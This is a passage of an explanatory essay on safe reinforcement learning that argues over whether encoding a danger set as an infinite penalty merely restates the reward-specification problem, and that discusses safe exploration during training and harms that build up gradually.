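$$\tilde{r}(s, a) = \begin{cases} r(s, a) & \text{if } f(s, a) \notin D \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If a safe policy exists, maximising the expected return with this reward gives the same best policies as before. The constraint is then another way of writing part of the objective, and choosing $D$ is part of the problem of specifying what an AI system should do. On this view, safe reinforcement learning does not solve that problem, because it relies on someone having already identified the bad outcomes correctly.

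One reply is that the designer only has to recognise a collision to put it into $D$, whereas an ordinary reward function also requires deciding how much speed or profit avoiding it is worth. The same danger set can also be used for many tasks, just as one ReGuard model protected several driving agents.

A constraint separate from the reward function also matters during training, because an agent that is still learning can make mistakes even when its reward function is perfect. A self-driving car that must never crash while it learns benefits from a safeguard based on an engineer's knowledge, and the engineer can build that safeguard without a complete account of what people value.

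We can also treat safe exploration as ordinary efficient learning. If we count all the reward an agent loses while it learns, one catastrophe can outweigh everything else, so an agent with a small total loss must have avoided catastrophes. But this only works if the reward function gives the catastrophe its proper weight, so we still have to specify correctly how bad it is.

The sharp boundary of $D$ is also a problem when harm is gradual. A robot arm that hits a table has had an accident, but an arm that wears out its joints by the way it moves has no clear moment of failure. Nested danger sets can represent several degrees of harm, but the designer still has to decide where each boundary lies.

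The replies are strongest where engineers can recognise and measure the harm, as with a crash or an overheated motor. They are weaker for an AI system whose actions have consequences that its designers can't foresee or judge. A learned danger set has the same problem, because people can't label a harm they don't recognise.
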